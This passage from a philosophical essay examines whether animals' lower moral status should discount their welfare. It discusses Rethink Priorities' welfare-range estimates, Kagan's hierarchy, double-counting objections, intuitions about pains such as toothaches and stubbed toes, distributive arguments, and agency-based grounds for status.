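The best-known example is the estimates that Fischer and his colleagues at Rethink Priorities produced for 11 farmed species, using research from 2021 and 2022. They assume hedonism and unitarianism, so the figures are not supposed to include any status adjustment. With the human range set at 1, the median estimate is 0.515 for pigs and 0.332 for chickens. These figures already allow for the chance that the animals aren't sentient and for possible differences in how fast they experience time. The estimates are very uncertain, with the figure for pigs running from 0.005 at the 5th percentile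 to 1.031 at the 95th.

To estimate intensity indirectly, the researchers asked what pleasure and pain are for. Rethink Priorities describes three main theories, in which these feelings represent what is good or bad for an animal, let it compare options, or help it learn. The team then searched the literature for more than 90 traits connected with these functions, many of them cognitive. *Moral Weight Explainer*, an unsigned guide to the project, sorts the traits into seven groups, including mental time travel, goal-directed behaviour, inhibitory control, social bonding and responses to pain. *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons*, a 2023 journal article on the method, also assumes hedonism but gives working memory and self-awareness as examples of suitable evidence.

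Several of these traits are closely related to capacities on Kagan's list. Mental time travel is part of long-term planning, and inhibitory control is part of self-governance. An animal that lacks them may therefore get a lower welfare figure before any adjustment for moral status.

As a simplified example, suppose a project scores animals on ten equally weighted traits. Humans have all ten and some animal has six, so the animal scores 0.6. Three of the four traits it lacks are planning, self-awareness and abstract thought. A hierarchist gives it a moral status of 0.7 because it lacks those three, and so values its welfare at 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the project had left those traits out, the animal would have scored 6 out of 7, or about 0.86, and the status of 0.7 would have reduced that to 0.6. Including the three traits therefore already lowered the animal's score by 30%, the same reduction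 the hierarchist makes.

If the three traits are good evidence of intensity, that reduction was right: the animal really does feel less, and the hierarchist needs some other reason to reduce its value again. If they aren't, the project has accidentally given the animal something like a lower status and called it a narrower welfare range. Rethink Priorities shares some of the doubts about particular traits, but kept those traits because each bears on welfare ranges according to some version of hedonism or some theory of what feelings are for.

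The estimates include more than cognition. The adjustment for how fast animals experience time can raise an animal's figure above the human one on some models, and the lists of what raises status include nothing equivalent. The team also suspects that carp and salmon score lower than pigs and chickens largely because scientists have studied them less. If a charity also gave salmon a low status because there is little evidence about their minds, it would be counting the same lack of evidence against them twice.

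Rethink Priorities accepts that discounting its estimates would be reasonable if unitarianism were false, though it thinks hierarchy is very hard to defend. The size of the discount should depend on which capacities the estimates already include. A hierarchist who wants cognition to count for less in the starting figure could look at the separate models behind it. According to *Moral Weight Explainer*, one emphasises emotions and responses to pain, while another compares cognitive traits with hedonic ones in the spirit of Mill's higher pleasures.

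Someone who thinks hedonism leaves out friendship and knowledge can correct for that separately. Rethink Priorities suggests that rejecting hedonism might reduce its estimates for animals by about two-thirds, which would lower the chicken's figure from 0.332 to about 0.11. The corrected figure already reflects the chicken's lack of those goods, so reducing it again because chickens can't form deep friendships or understand science would need a reason other than that lack.

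### If welfare ranges do not differ

The overlap would disappear if sophisticated minds did not have wider welfare ranges. The philosopher Tatjana Višak argues that they do not in her 2017 chapter *Cross-Species Comparisons of Welfare*, which Rethink Priorities discusses. On her "self-fulfillment" theory, a dog or squirrel that is as well off as it can be fares just as well as a human who is as well off as she can be.

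One of Višak's arguments concerns who should get help first. Schukraft illustrates it with a mouse whose welfare can reach 10 and a human whose welfare can reach 100. If the mouse is at 9 and the human at 10, the mouse is slightly worse off, so prioritarians and egalitarians should help the mouse first, other things being equal. That seems wrong, because the mouse is doing almost as well as it can and the human is doing very badly for a human. Višak blames the theory of welfare that puts them on different scales. If both scales had the same maximum, the mouse would be at nine-tenths of it and the human at one-tenth, so the human should get help first.

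The example doesn't prove that the ranges are equal, because the awkward result also depends on giving priority to the worse off and on giving the mouse and the human the same status. Kagan keeps the different scales and rejects equal status. Others could reject the priority for the worse off, although neither Kagan nor Višak does.

If Višak is right, abstract thought does not widen the human's welfare range, so a hierarchist who cites it as a ground of status has not already counted it in the range. In the earlier example, an animal with a status of 0.2 loses its whole range. That loss would now be 1 unit of welfare, the same as the person's, and would count for 0.2 after the status adjustment instead of 0.04. Cognition could still affect the welfare at stake in a particular case, for instance by making a frightening procedure easier to bear, so the hierarchist would have to check for that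 separately.

A unitarian who accepts Višak's view has to say that a squirrel's fall from its best possible state to its worst is as bad as a human's. Many people will find that hard to believe, and a status weight is an obvious way to avoid it. So if Višak is right, hierarchists are less open to the charge of double counting and have more reason to use a status weight.

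## Second check: whether cases support a separate weight

The welfare figure may already reflect many of the capacities that hierarchists cite as grounds for higher status. To show that status matters as well, a hierarchist needs a case in which a human and an animal have the same amount of welfare at stake and the human still has the stronger claim.

Kagan thinks there are such cases. But in a passage Lloyd quotes, he writes that he finds it "impossible to construct a case" in which we can be completely sure the stakes are equal. This concession matters because even a slight suspicion that the human has more to lose could decide an otherwise even choice.

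### Toothaches and stubbed toes

Kagan's example of the human and the mouse with equally painful toothaches echoes an earlier one by Kazez. Lloyd agrees with Kagan that the human's toothache matters more, but for a different reason. People build friendships, study and express themselves in ways that a mouse can't, and a toothache interferes with all of this. The human therefore loses more welfare than the mouse, even though the pain is the same. Lloyd cites the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who says that pain typically has a higher "opportunity cost" for human beings.

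Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pain itself reduces the human's and the mouse's welfare by 1 unit each, and that the human loses another 2 because she can't enjoy dinner with an old friend. A unitarian will already say that her toothache is three times as bad as the mouse's. Someone who thinks it is fifteen times as bad needs a further explanation, and a status weight of five would provide one. But people rarely have numerical intuitions about toothaches. Kagan judges only that the human's toothache matters more, and the lost dinner is enough to explain that.

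Lloyd chooses a much briefer pain to make the stakes equal. A human and a dog each stub a toe, and it hurts them equally. The human was walking, doing nothing in particular. Neither expected the pain, which soon fades, and both forget it at once. Lloyd's intuition is that the human's pain is no more important than the dog's, and he would help the dog first if its pain were slightly worse.

Kagan shared Lloyd's intuition when Lloyd first described this case to him. But he later wrote that he was inclined to think the human's pain counts more, though he felt this less strongly than he did about the toothaches. A weaker intuition is roughly what one would expect if most of his intuition about the toothaches came from the disruption a toothache causes. The remaining intuition might be a response to status, or a habit formed in ordinary cases, where humans usually do have more to lose. Lloyd's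 own intuition is not strong evidence either, since he is a unitarian and his theory may have influenced it.

Brouwer and van der Deijl describe a similar case, in which a villain forces us to divide a fixed amount of pain between a human and an animal. Both will forget the pain immediately afterwards. They ask why it should matter that the human can appreciate fine art.

The villain case is part of their own version of the double-counting objection, published in the same year as Schukraft's. They find it unfair and unnecessary to count a human's capacities twice when we choose between saving a human's life and an animal's. In the villain case, those capacities don't affect the stakes, so it is hard to see why they should affect the choice at all. A hierarchist could reply that appreciating art, or being able to plan one's life, entitles a person to a kind of respect that applies even to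 forgotten pains. But she would need another argument for that, because the case itself doesn't make it seem true.

### Could status matter only for serious harms?

Lloyd accepts that his stubbed-toe example doesn't rule out every kind of hierarchy. Status might matter only for harms above a certain severity, which would explain why it seems irrelevant to a stubbed toe. But serious harms are also the ones that ruin plans and friendships, so status would start to count just where the human's capacities are most likely to have raised the stakes already. This view would also be hard to test, since brief, forgettable pains are the best way anyone has found to keep the stakes equal.

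Another possibility, which Lloyd considers less ad hoc, is that status matters more and more as the pain gets worse:

D = (1 + ε)^(m × h)

Here D is how morally bad the pain is, h is the amount of pain, m is proportional to the sufferer's status, and ε is a small positive number. Suppose ε is 0.01, and m is 1 for the human and 0.2 for the dog. If a stubbed toe causes 1 unit of pain, D is almost the same for both, at about 1.010 for the human and 1.002 for the dog. If each suffers 500 units instead, D is about 145 for the human and 2.7 for the dog.

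The figures for the stubbed toes are close only because the formula sets D to 1 when there is no pain. If we subtract that 1, the human's stubbed toe counts for about 0.010 and the dog's for about 0.002, so the human's is five times as bad, as it would be if we multiplied pain by status.

The formula also conflicts with Lloyd's other intuition, that the dog should come first if its pain is slightly worse. D is higher whenever m × h is higher, so the formula ranks any two pains in the same order as simple multiplication. With these numbers, the dog should come first only if its pain is more than five times as great as the human's. A hierarchist who shares both of Lloyd's intuitions is therefore better off with a severity threshold, despite its drawbacks.

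### The argument from distribution

Kagan has another argument, which doesn't depend on finding a case with equal stakes. In *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism*, Ouyang (2024) calls it Kagan's strongest argument but rejects it.

Many people would be troubled by a society in which men are extremely well off and women extremely badly off, however much welfare there was in total, and would want to help the women first. Philosophers have proposed several principles to explain why. Egalitarians object to the inequality itself, and prioritarians give extra weight to the women's gains because the women are worse off. Sufficientarians want everyone to reach a decent minimum. Others hold that people should get what they deserve, and the women are no less deserving than the men.

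If mice have the same moral status as people, it seems these principles should apply to them on the same terms. But even a contented mouse probably has far less welfare than most people, so mice would be like the women in the example, only worse off. In a passage that Crummett (2021) quotes in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, Kagan imagines us leaving out expensive cheeses for mice and carrots for rabbits to reduce the inequality. He finds this absurd and would rather give up unitarianism than the principles of fair distribution.

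Schukraft's example, mentioned earlier in connection with Višak, illustrates the problem with a mouse whose welfare is 9 out of a possible 10 and a human whose welfare is 10 out of a possible 100. If we can give one more unit to either of them, egalitarians and prioritarians who are also unitarians should give it to the mouse.

Kagan's solution, in *Hierarchy and the Value of Outcomes*, is that an animal has a weaker claim than a person at the same level of welfare, because its status is lower. A simple way to apply this is to divide each being's welfare by its status before deciding who is worse off. If the mouse's status is 0.1 and the human's is 1, the mouse's adjusted level is 9 ÷ 0.1 = 90 and the human's is 10 ÷ 1 = 10. The human now counts as much worse off, so she should get the extra unit.

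This calculation divides a being's welfare level by its status to show how well off it is for something of that status. It is easy to confuse with the usual status adjustment, which multiplies gains and losses by status to show how much each one matters. Multiplying here would reduce the mouse's level to 0.9 and make its claim look even stronger.

| How to compare their welfare | Mouse | Human | Who is worse off |
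|---|---|---|---|
| Actual level | 9 | 10 | Mouse |
| Level multiplied by status | 0.9 | 10 | Mouse |
| Level divided by status | 90 | 10 | Human |
| Level as a share of the highest possible | 90% | 10% | Human |

In the last row, the human comes first even though status isn't used. The result matches the row above because the mouse's status of 0.1 is also the ratio of the highest level the mouse can reach to the highest level the human can reach. So a unitarian could agree with Kagan about whom to help if she thinks being badly off means falling far short of what one's life could be. She could still hold that a stubbed toe is equally bad for a mouse and a human. Even if the argument from distribution succeeds, it doesn't show that each unit of a human's welfare matters more. Kagan argues for that separately, using cases such as the toothaches.

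Dividing welfare by status also gives the wrong result when welfare is negative. If the mouse's welfare is −5 and the human's is −40, their adjusted levels are −50 and −40. The mouse now has the stronger claim, although the human is suffering far more and the adjustment was supposed to weaken the mouse's claim. Kagan acknowledges that the details of his approach are uncertain and his modified version of the priority view has problems.

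Sufficientarians can avoid this difficulty. As Crummett explains, Kagan suggests that they could set a lower minimum for beings of lower status. Suppose the minimum is 50 for a human and 5 for a mouse. A mouse at 9 has enough, while a human at 10 is 40 units short. If the mouse is at −5 and the human at −40, the mouse is 10 units short and the human 90, so the human still comes first. With a single minimum of 50, no mouse could have enough, because a mouse's welfare can't rise above 10.

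### Whether unitarians must favour the mouse

Brouwer and van der Deijl find the argument from distribution highly compelling, but they think a unitarian can resist it. For a prioritarian, the value of a benefit depends on its size as well as on who receives it. Suppose we have $10 to spend on either a malaria net for a person or an expensive cheese for a mouse. The cheese might move the mouse further up its own scale, but the net could still add far more welfare, in which case a prioritarian may well buy the net.

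To illustrate with the earlier figures, suppose a prioritarian divides each benefit by the recipient's current welfare. A unit for the mouse then counts as 1/9 and a unit for the human as 1/10, so the human should come first if she gains more than about 1.1 times as much as the mouse. This condition is easy to meet because the mouse can gain only 1 more unit, while the human can gain 90.

The test is harder to pass if the human is comfortable. If her welfare is already 80, she would have to gain about 9 units for every unit the mouse would gain. A malaria net for a poor family might pass, while a nicer lunch for a rich person might not. The reply therefore works better for aid to the worst-off people than for most of what well-off people spend on themselves.

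Brouwer and van der Deijl add that there may be little we can do for mice. We can't extend their lives by much, leaving out cheese may disturb their habitat, and they can't tell us what they would prefer. People may also be able to suffer more than mice, so the worst-off individuals might be human. Both points make unitarianism less demanding in practice. But Brouwer and van der Deijl admit that their reply about the size of benefits may not work for sufficientarians. They also find it surprising that Kagan objects to a theory for demanding too much, because his first book, *The Limits of Morality*, defends consequentialism against that complaint.

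Ouyang doubts that these replies succeed but doesn't explain why. Crummett thinks practical limits are a good answer to Kagan when he seems to object that unitarians would have to spend a great deal on mice, but not when he objects to the very idea that it is unfair for mice to have less welfare than people. If it is unfair, we would have a strong reason to help a mouse rather than a comfortable person whenever we could help either by the same amount, however rarely that happens.

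Crummett replies to this second objection that Kagan's own view has similar consequences. In fantasy stories, elves often have minds much like ours but live for many centuries. Since Kagan bases status on psychological capacities, he should say that elves and humans have the same status. It would then follow that humans are a severely disadvantaged group, and that a society of humans and elves should strongly favour its humans to make up for their short lives, a conclusion few readers of fantasy would accept.

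Greenland sharks live for an estimated 300 to 500 years, and mice for a year or two. Nobody knows much about the sharks' minds, but Crummett supposes they are about as sophisticated as those of mice, and says another pair of species would do if they aren't. On Kagan's view, a zookeeper would then have a strong reason to improve the mice's enclosure instead of the sharks', even if the sharks would benefit much more. That seems as odd as leaving out cheese for mice to make them more equal to people.

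Crummett suspects that we are less troubled by inequalities that arise naturally. Many people object to the gap in life expectancy between Black and white Americans because racism causes it, but they object much less, if at all, to the gap between people with good and bad genes. If natural inequalities do matter less, a unitarian can say that the gap between people and mice matters less too. If they don't, our intuitions about natural inequalities are unreliable, and Kagan shouldn't rely on his intuition about the mice.

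Kagan might reply that fairness concerns how well off beings are at a given time, and that an elf need not be better off than a human on any particular day. But if length of life didn't matter to fairness, it would be hard to explain what is wrong with the racial gap in life expectancy. Kagan might instead become a sufficientarian and say that both elves and humans have good enough lives. Crummett answers that we think eighty years is enough only because that is roughly how long people live. It would be quite a coincidence if the true minimum for a good enough life matched the human lifespan, and to elves, a death at eighty would seem as premature as a child's death seems to us.

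### Why intuitions about animals may be unreliable

Crummett leaves open whether we should trust our intuitions. Ouyang argues that we shouldn't trust the intuition behind the argument from distribution, which is that spending most of our resources on animals would be absurd. An emperor of ancient China would have found it just as absurd to give most of his wealth to ordinary people. Powerful people tend to confuse what is right with what suits them. Ouyang cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who says that power also makes them less compassionate, more arrogant and more likely to treat others as objects. Humans have even more power over animals than emperors had over their subjects, and unlike those subjects, animals can't petition, boycott or rebel to correct the bias.

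Sebo is just as suspicious of intuitions about particular cases. He thinks we underestimate animals' capacities, partly because we notice happiness and independence more easily in other people. If an animal leads a dull life, we tend to blame its limited mind when the cause may be how we keep it. We also have an interest in giving animals a low status, since a higher one would force us to change much of how we live. Kagan might suggest that we correct for this by giving animals somewhat more weight than seems right, but Sebo replies that our sense of how much more would be biased too. He would rather rely on general principles, such as equal consideration of interests.

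Sebo also points out that we can have good reasons to favour humans that don't depend on their status. For example, we usually know better how to help another person, and we have relationships with people in which each side owes the other something. Someone who imagines the two toothaches may be responding to reasons like these, even if Kagan has told her to set them aside.

Lloyd's simpler explanation is that we feel more sympathy for people because it is easier to imagine being another person than being a dog. We also see less animal suffering than human suffering, often because we avoid it. The ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi remarked that gentlemen stay away from the kitchen because they can't bear to eat animals whose cries they have heard. Lloyd also cites a 2016 study of Italian veterinary students by Elisa Silvia Colombo and colleagues. Students who saw animals more as things to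 use tended to have less empathy for them, though it is unclear which caused the other.

These explanations weaken the evidence for hierarchy but don't show that it is false. Someone with a stake in a dispute may still be right about it, and Ouyang says that exposing the bias doesn't prove that we should redistribute our resources to animals. The explanations also don't affect Kagan's abstract argument, which doesn't rely on particular cases.

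They also don't undermine every intuition equally. A bias towards humans would help explain why the human's toothache seems more important, but it can't explain why the dog's stubbed toe seems just as important as the human's. If anything, it should have made the human's stubbed toe seem more important to Lloyd. That makes his case somewhat better evidence than Kagan's, but it is still weak evidence because the two philosophers don't clearly agree about it.

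### What experiments could add

Asking more people would at least reduce the dependence on a few philosophers. Kagan thinks common sense favours hierarchy, although he says so cautiously in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* because some people apparently believe that animals don't count at all. Most people do regard humans as much more important than other animals, but they may do so because humans have more to lose, because humans have more sophisticated minds, or simply because they are human. Only the second reason would support the kind of status weight Kagan defends.

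Psychological evidence suggests that species membership alone explains a significant part of the preference. If so, the preference's popularity gives Kagan's view little support, since he thinks a being's status depends on its own features, not the group it belongs to.

Lloyd also cites experiments by the psychologist Lucius Caviola and colleagues on a different question, whether it is acceptable to harm animals and humans for the greater good. He expects many people to think it wrong to take one healthy person's organs to save five others, but acceptable to do the same with rabbits. Someone could believe this because she thinks people have stronger rights against being used, and still think that a rabbit's pain is as bad as an equal pain in a human.

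A better test would vary species and mental capacity separately and keep the welfare at stake the same. It could use Lloyd's example of Romulus, a dog born with the mind of a typical human through a genetic fluke. Suppose Romulus, an ordinary dog and a human each stub a toe and forget it at once. If people cared less about both dogs than about the human, they would be responding to species. If they cared equally about Romulus and the human but less about the ordinary dog, they would be giving weight to capacity. Lloyd and Kagan both think that Romulus's welfare matters as much as that of a human with the same capacities, and they disagree only about the ordinary dog.

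The same test would be harder to run with an AI system in place of Romulus. Someone who gave its reported pain less weight might doubt that it felt any pain, which is a doubt about welfare, not status. The experimenters would have to ask participants to assume that the pain was real, and then check that they did.

Even a clear result wouldn't settle the moral question, because a widespread belief can be mistaken. It would matter to Kagan, though, since he treats a conflict with widely shared intuitions as a reason to reject a theory. Ouyang points out that the same method can count against Kagan's own view. Suppose two women have headaches that are equally painful and reduce their welfare equally, but one woman has a worse memory. If mental capacities determined how much a pain matters, the forgetful woman's headache would matter slightly less. Kagan admits that almost everyone rejects this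 conclusion.

This comparison is better evidence about capacity than the toothaches are, because both sufferers are human and species can't affect the answer. Kagan might say that memory differs too little among ordinary adults to matter. His fuller reply is that moral rules suited to our limits put all ordinary adults on a single level of status.

Ouyang objects by imagining an alien that can distinguish more than 100,000 levels of status. It ranks one man, Peter, at 1.1 and another, Luka, at 1, while humans rank both at 1. A doctor can save only one of them. Peter would lose 1 unit of welfare by dying, and Luka would lose 1.05. On the alien's ranking, Peter's loss counts for 1.1 and Luka's for 1.05, so the doctor should save Peter. On the human ranking, she should save Luka. If the right levels depend on how many their users can distinguish, both answers are correct, which Ouyang finds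 implausible.

Kagan could accept that different rules are right for aliens and humans, just as they can be for experts and beginners. But then the two women would have the same status only because we are bad at telling people's capacities apart, and their status would differ if we got better at it. That is not why most people think the forgetful woman's headache matters as much as the other woman's.

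## Grounding status in agency instead of welfare

A hierarchist who can't rest her view on cases needs a reason for the status weight other than how well a being's life can go. Agency is the obvious candidate. On this reply, we owe a person something because she can govern her own life, however much or little she can enjoy it.

### Schukraft's suggestion and Delon's question

Schukraft suggested that hierarchists could avoid his own objection by basing status on different characteristics from those that determine the welfare range. In an exchange about his report, he gave the example of a hedonist, who thinks a being's welfare range depends only on how good or bad it can feel, but who also thinks its status depends on autonomy or rationality.

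Suppose, with invented figures, that horses can feel as much pleasure and pain as people but have only a fifth of people's capacity for self-government. Both species then have a welfare range of 1, but a person's status is 1 and a horse's is 0.2. A horse that falls from its best possible state to its worst loses 1 unit of welfare, which counts as 0.2 after adjusting for status. Self-government affects this result only once, through status. A species can also have a higher status than welfare range. If it governed itself as well as people do but felt everything half as strongly, its range would be 0.5 and its status would be 1.

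Delon accepts this but asks what makes such characteristics matter, if not their contribution to welfare. Some philosophers think that just having a valuable feature is enough, and his examples of such features include rationality, autonomy, being human and being created by God. He calls this view coherent and allows that it may not be arbitrary, but he can't see why a property should affect how we treat a being if it has nothing to do with what harms or benefits that being.

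Another reader put the same worry to Schukraft more bluntly, asking why autonomy should count when the range of light a being can see does not. Many birds see a wider range of light than people do, and nobody thinks this makes their pain more important. This reader would rather penalise a being twice for something relevant to its welfare than once for something that isn't. The hierarchist can reduce the risk of double counting by choosing a property less closely related to welfare, but it then becomes harder to explain why that property matters at all.

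### Why agency might matter in its own right

Kagan makes his best case for agency early in his book, using a scenario from the philosopher Lori Gruen. Aliens have kidnapped you for an intergalactic zoo, and you try to talk them into letting you go. You might mention that you'll be lonely and bored, but you would mostly tell them that you have plans, that other people are relying on you, and that you don't want to be there. Kagan points out that most of this speech concerns your will, which the aliens are overriding, rather than your feelings.

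He uses the speech mainly to suggest that agency might be enough for moral standing, but a hierarchist needs only the weaker claim that agency affects status. He adds that someone who thinks standing requires sentience can still accept this weaker claim, because the details of a being's plans and preferences may determine how others have to treat it.

Immanuel Kant gave the idea its classic form in the eighteenth century. He thought that something has a price if we could replace it with something else of equal value. A rational being, who can set her own ends and ask whether she ought to pursue them, has a dignity that nothing can replace, so we must never treat her merely as a means. This dignity doesn't depend on how happy she is or could be. It calls for respect, and someone can make her very happy without showing her respect.

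In *Suffering and Moral Status*, McMahan (2021) draws a similar contrast without Kant's theory. He imagines "unconnected individuals", which feel pleasure and pain but have no memories, desires or intentions. He thinks nothing important would change if one of them vanished and an exact duplicate went on to have the same pleasant experiences. An unconnected individual's suffering matters, but the individual is little more than the place where the suffering happens. A person is much more than that, so McMahan thinks we have two kinds of reason not to make her suffer, one based on how bad the suffering is and the other on what she is.

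Kant's version doesn't suit a hierarchist as it stands, because Kant thinks all rational beings have the same dignity and we owe animals nothing directly. That is close to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* calls human exceptionalism, the view that distinctly human capacities give humans a moral status that other animals lack. Kagan rejects this view. According to Sebo, Kagan thinks agency and autonomy come in degrees and many animals have some of each. He doubts that anyone will find a capacity that calls for respect, doesn't come in degrees, and belongs to people but not to animals.

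Appealing to agency does not commit anyone to a hierarchy of moral status either. In *The Agency Account of Moral Status*, Wilcox (2017) uses agency to defend the equal status of humans and other animals.

### Wronging someone without making her worse off

Delon's question has a better answer for agency than for eyesight, because an agent can accept or refuse what others want to do to her, and this bears directly on how they may treat her. Her refusal can matter even when what she refuses would do her good. McMahan imagines a woman whose future holds much more bad than good for her. She understands this but wants to go on living, and refuses to let anyone kill her. A painless death would not harm her and might benefit her, but anyone who killed her would still wrong her.

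Milder paternalism and deception have the same structure. Suppose a patient asks her doctor for her test results. If he tells her she is dying, she will spend her last good month in dread. He lies, and she has a happy month and never finds out. A hedonist has to say the lie made her better off, but many people would say the doctor wronged her.

Someone with a broader theory of welfare may reply that she was worse off than she seemed, because she wanted the truth, or because knowledge and control over one's own life are good in themselves. But if the lie lowered her welfare by 2 units through lost knowledge and autonomy and spared her 10 units of dread, she still gained 8 units overall. If her welfare were the only thing the doctor owed her, he would have done the right thing. Anyone who thinks he wronged her must believe that he owed her something else as well.

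Utilitarians can reply that doctors who lie usually do harm and damage trust, so we are right to be strongly averse to medical lies, but that this aversion misleads us in the rare case where a lie helps. The example therefore doesn't prove Kant right, but it does answer the charge that a property unconnected with welfare could only matter arbitrarily. The patient's agency matters to how the doctor should treat her because the decision was hers to make, and nothing similar is true of the colours she can see.

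### When agency is itself part of welfare

It is harder to separate what grounds status from what contributes to welfare if autonomy and achievement are good for the agent. In *Agential value*, written for a 2023 symposium, Delon argues that agency is itself a source of welfare. An agent does well when it achieves its aims and badly when something frustrates them, and it can also benefit from planning, exploring and playing. He thinks this could be true even of an agent that feels nothing.

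Delon's own answer to the question he put to Schukraft is that agency matters because it makes things good or bad for the agent. He still assumes that all and only beings with welfare have moral status, meaning what this discussion has called standing. His answer gives agents a claim on our concern, but it doesn't support the extra weight a hierarchist wants, because if agency matters by contributing to welfare, an accurate welfare figure already includes that contribution.

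Agency can also increase the welfare lost in cases that seem to be only about pain. Suppose a composer and a dog each spend an afternoon in equal pain, and each loses 5 units of welfare from the pain itself. The composer loses another 3 units because she can't work, so she loses 8 in total. A hierarchist might now double her loss to 16 on the grounds that pain frustrates an agent's projects, but the 3 units already account for that. If the hierarchist doubles it because agents deserve respect, that is a different reason, and whether 16 is right depends on whether respect for an agent affects how much her pain matters.

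The overlap is greatest on desire theories, on which welfare consists in getting what one prefers. Kagan uses "agency" broadly, for having preferences and acting on them, so a being with more aims, or more complex ones, may have more welfare at stake simply because it is more of an agent. But respecting someone's decision differs from satisfying her desires. If the dying patient wants a peaceful month more than she wants the truth, lying to her gives her more of what she wants but still takes the decision away from her.

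Simple hedonism keeps agency and welfare furthest apart in theory, but a hedonist's welfare estimates may already reflect agency in practice. The estimates from Rethink Priorities, for example, may do so through traits such as inhibitory control.

### From respect to heavier pain

Even if agency calls for respect independently of welfare, that alone doesn't justify a status weight, which multiplies every unit of a being's welfare, including the pain of a stubbed toe. McMahan quotes DeGrazia's rhetorical question about how intelligence or sensitivity could be "relevant to how much a certain amount of pain or suffering matters". A hierarchist has to answer that question to defend the weight.

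Respecting agency and multiplying welfare by status can lead to opposite choices. Suppose an injection would spare a woman 10 units of pain, but she understands this and refuses it. The same injection would spare a dog 10 units, but the dog struggles because it doesn't like needles. If the woman's status is 1 and the dog's is 0.2, her benefit counts for 10 and the dog's for 2. The multiplier therefore makes the case for ignoring the woman's refusal five times as strong as the case for holding down the dog. Anyone who respects agency would instead hold down the dog and leave the woman alone.

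A hierarchist can avoid this result by adding a rule against forcing treatment on people, and Kagan thinks status affects rights as well as the value of welfare. But then the rule accounts for the respect we owe the woman, and the hierarchist still needs a reason to multiply her pain by 1 and the dog's by 0.2.

The best place to look for such a reason is a case in which nobody deceives, forces or overrules anyone. McMahan describes one based on his own kidney stones, which caused pain so extreme that it seemed to fill his mind and drive out thought. He thinks a dog or a chimpanzee could have almost exactly the same experience. Suppose a stranger can relieve either McMahan or the animal. The stranger tosses a coin, and the animal wins.

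McMahan thinks the stranger should have helped him. He could complain that persons have reason to favour one another, or that his pain was keeping him from more than the animal's was. But he doubts that he could in good faith demand priority because of his higher moral status, since the stranger saw two beings in agony, judged their suffering to be about equally bad and gave them equal chances. McMahan's doubt carries more weight than Lloyd's intuition about the stubbed toes because McMahan, unlike Lloyd, believes in a hierarchy of moral status.

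His intuitions about killing are very different. He suspects most people would think it worse to kill a person without her consent when she has only a week to live than to kill a cow with ten contented years ahead of it. The cow would lose more, so the size of the loss can't explain this. He also points out that we regard murdering a 50-year-old as no less wrong than murdering a 30-year-old, though the younger victim usually loses far more good life. The amount of pain, by contrast, matters a great deal, since torturing someone for twenty hours is much worse than doing so for ten seconds.

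These judgements fit the idea that respect explains much of what is wrong with killing a person, while the badness of pain depends mainly on how much of it there is. On this view, persons can have a higher status where killing is concerned even though equal pains count equally. McMahan finds this position attractive but unsatisfying, because he thinks the reasons against killing and against causing suffering aren't fundamentally different. Death is bad mainly because it deprives someone of a good life, whereas suffering is bad in itself. It would be strange if a person's status gave us a reason not to deprive her of something good but no reason not to inflict something bad on her.

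He adds that we generally think it worse to make someone suffer than to prevent an equal amount of happiness. One possible explanation is that a person's status counts more strongly against causing her suffering than against preventing her happiness.

This argument works best for suffering that someone inflicts. A torturer defies his victim's will just as a murderer does, so if respect for the victim's will forbids murder, it presumably forbids torture too. The argument works less well for pain that nobody inflicts, such as McMahan's pain from a kidney stone. A stranger who helps the dog instead of McMahan has not defied his will. A charity deciding whose illness to treat is in the stranger's position, so a weight that reflected only the wrong of defying someone's will would not apply to its decision.

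McMahan's other argument compares a person with one of the unconnected individuals, a creature without memories or aims. Even if both would suffer equally and the suffering had no further effects, he finds it hard to believe that our reason not to inflict it is no stronger in the person's case. Many readers will agree, but the example doesn't isolate agency, since the creature also lacks any mental connection with its own past or future. The example also has little bearing on ordinary animals. McMahan thinks that all adult mammals have memories and desires that connect their lives over time, so a dog has such connections too, though to a lesser degree than a person.

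There is also the matter of how the two reasons combine. In one of McMahan's examples, an unconnected individual's suffering has a badness of 100 and a person's has a badness of 90. If the person's status doubles the strength of the reason to help her, it comes to 180 and she should get help first. He suspects that adding is more plausible than multiplying, as long as the reason from status grows when the suffering gets worse. If it grows in exact proportion, the two methods agree:

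90 + (1 × 90) = 2 × 90 = 180

If the reason from status had a fixed strength of, say, 5, the person's total would be 95 and the unconnected individual should get help first. So a multiplier is justified only if the claims of agency increase in proportion to the amount of pain. The demands of respect don't obviously increase this way. Lying to a patient about a fatal illness is worse than lying to her about a cold because the decision is more important to her life, and it would still be worse if neither illness hurt.

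### Agency without experience

Kagan's abstract argument for hierarchy supports a status based on agency only if agency is one of the features that give a being moral standing. He thinks permanently turning off HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would wrong it, even if HAL felt nothing. To make sense of agents without feelings, he defines a desire as a disposition to act in ways that one believes tend to bring about some state of affairs.

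Brouwer and van der Deijl object that this definition includes far too much. A thermostat represents a room's temperature and acts to correct it, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett was willing to credit thermostats with very simple beliefs and desires. Moss grows away from the sun and towards the damp, dark places where it flourishes. Kagan denies that plants have standing because, he says, they don't care about being harmed, while animals do. Brouwer and van der Deijl agree, but only because they think that caring, in the morally relevant sense, involves an experience of caring. Kagan also imagines robots from another planet that feel nothing but express deep concern for their offspring. Brouwer and van der Deijl ask whether someone moved by the robots' pleas has simply been fooled.

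They think this leaves Kagan with a dilemma. If agency is only a matter of behaviour, it doesn't seem important enough to give anything moral standing, but if it involves experience, only sentient beings have it.

Brouwer and van der Deijl report Kagan's private reply in a note. He suggests that beliefs and desires might require more complex representations and more complex interaction with varying circumstances. HAL would then have beliefs and desires, while thermostats and plants would not. Brouwer and van der Deijl are not yet convinced that anyone can draw a principled line between levels of complexity. Many important distinctions have blurred edges, so the lack of a sharp line is not a serious problem by itself. But Kagan still has to explain why complexity should matter. If a thermostat's dispositions give it no claim on us, it isn't clear why a much larger and more flexible set of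 dispositions should, unless at some point there is someone who minds what happens.

If Brouwer and van der Deijl are right, a hierarchist who relies on agency can't use Kagan's presumption that more of whatever gives a being standing gives it a higher status. As they say, she would have to explain why agency affects status when only sentience gives standing. She could find an explanation in Harman's point, which Rethink Priorities quotes, that a property might raise a being's status only in combination with certain others. Agency might matter a great deal in a being that can feel, even if it doesn't matter at all in a thermostat. Similarly, the dying patient presumably has to be conscious for her doctor to wrong her, but that doesn't mean the wrong consists in making her feel worse.

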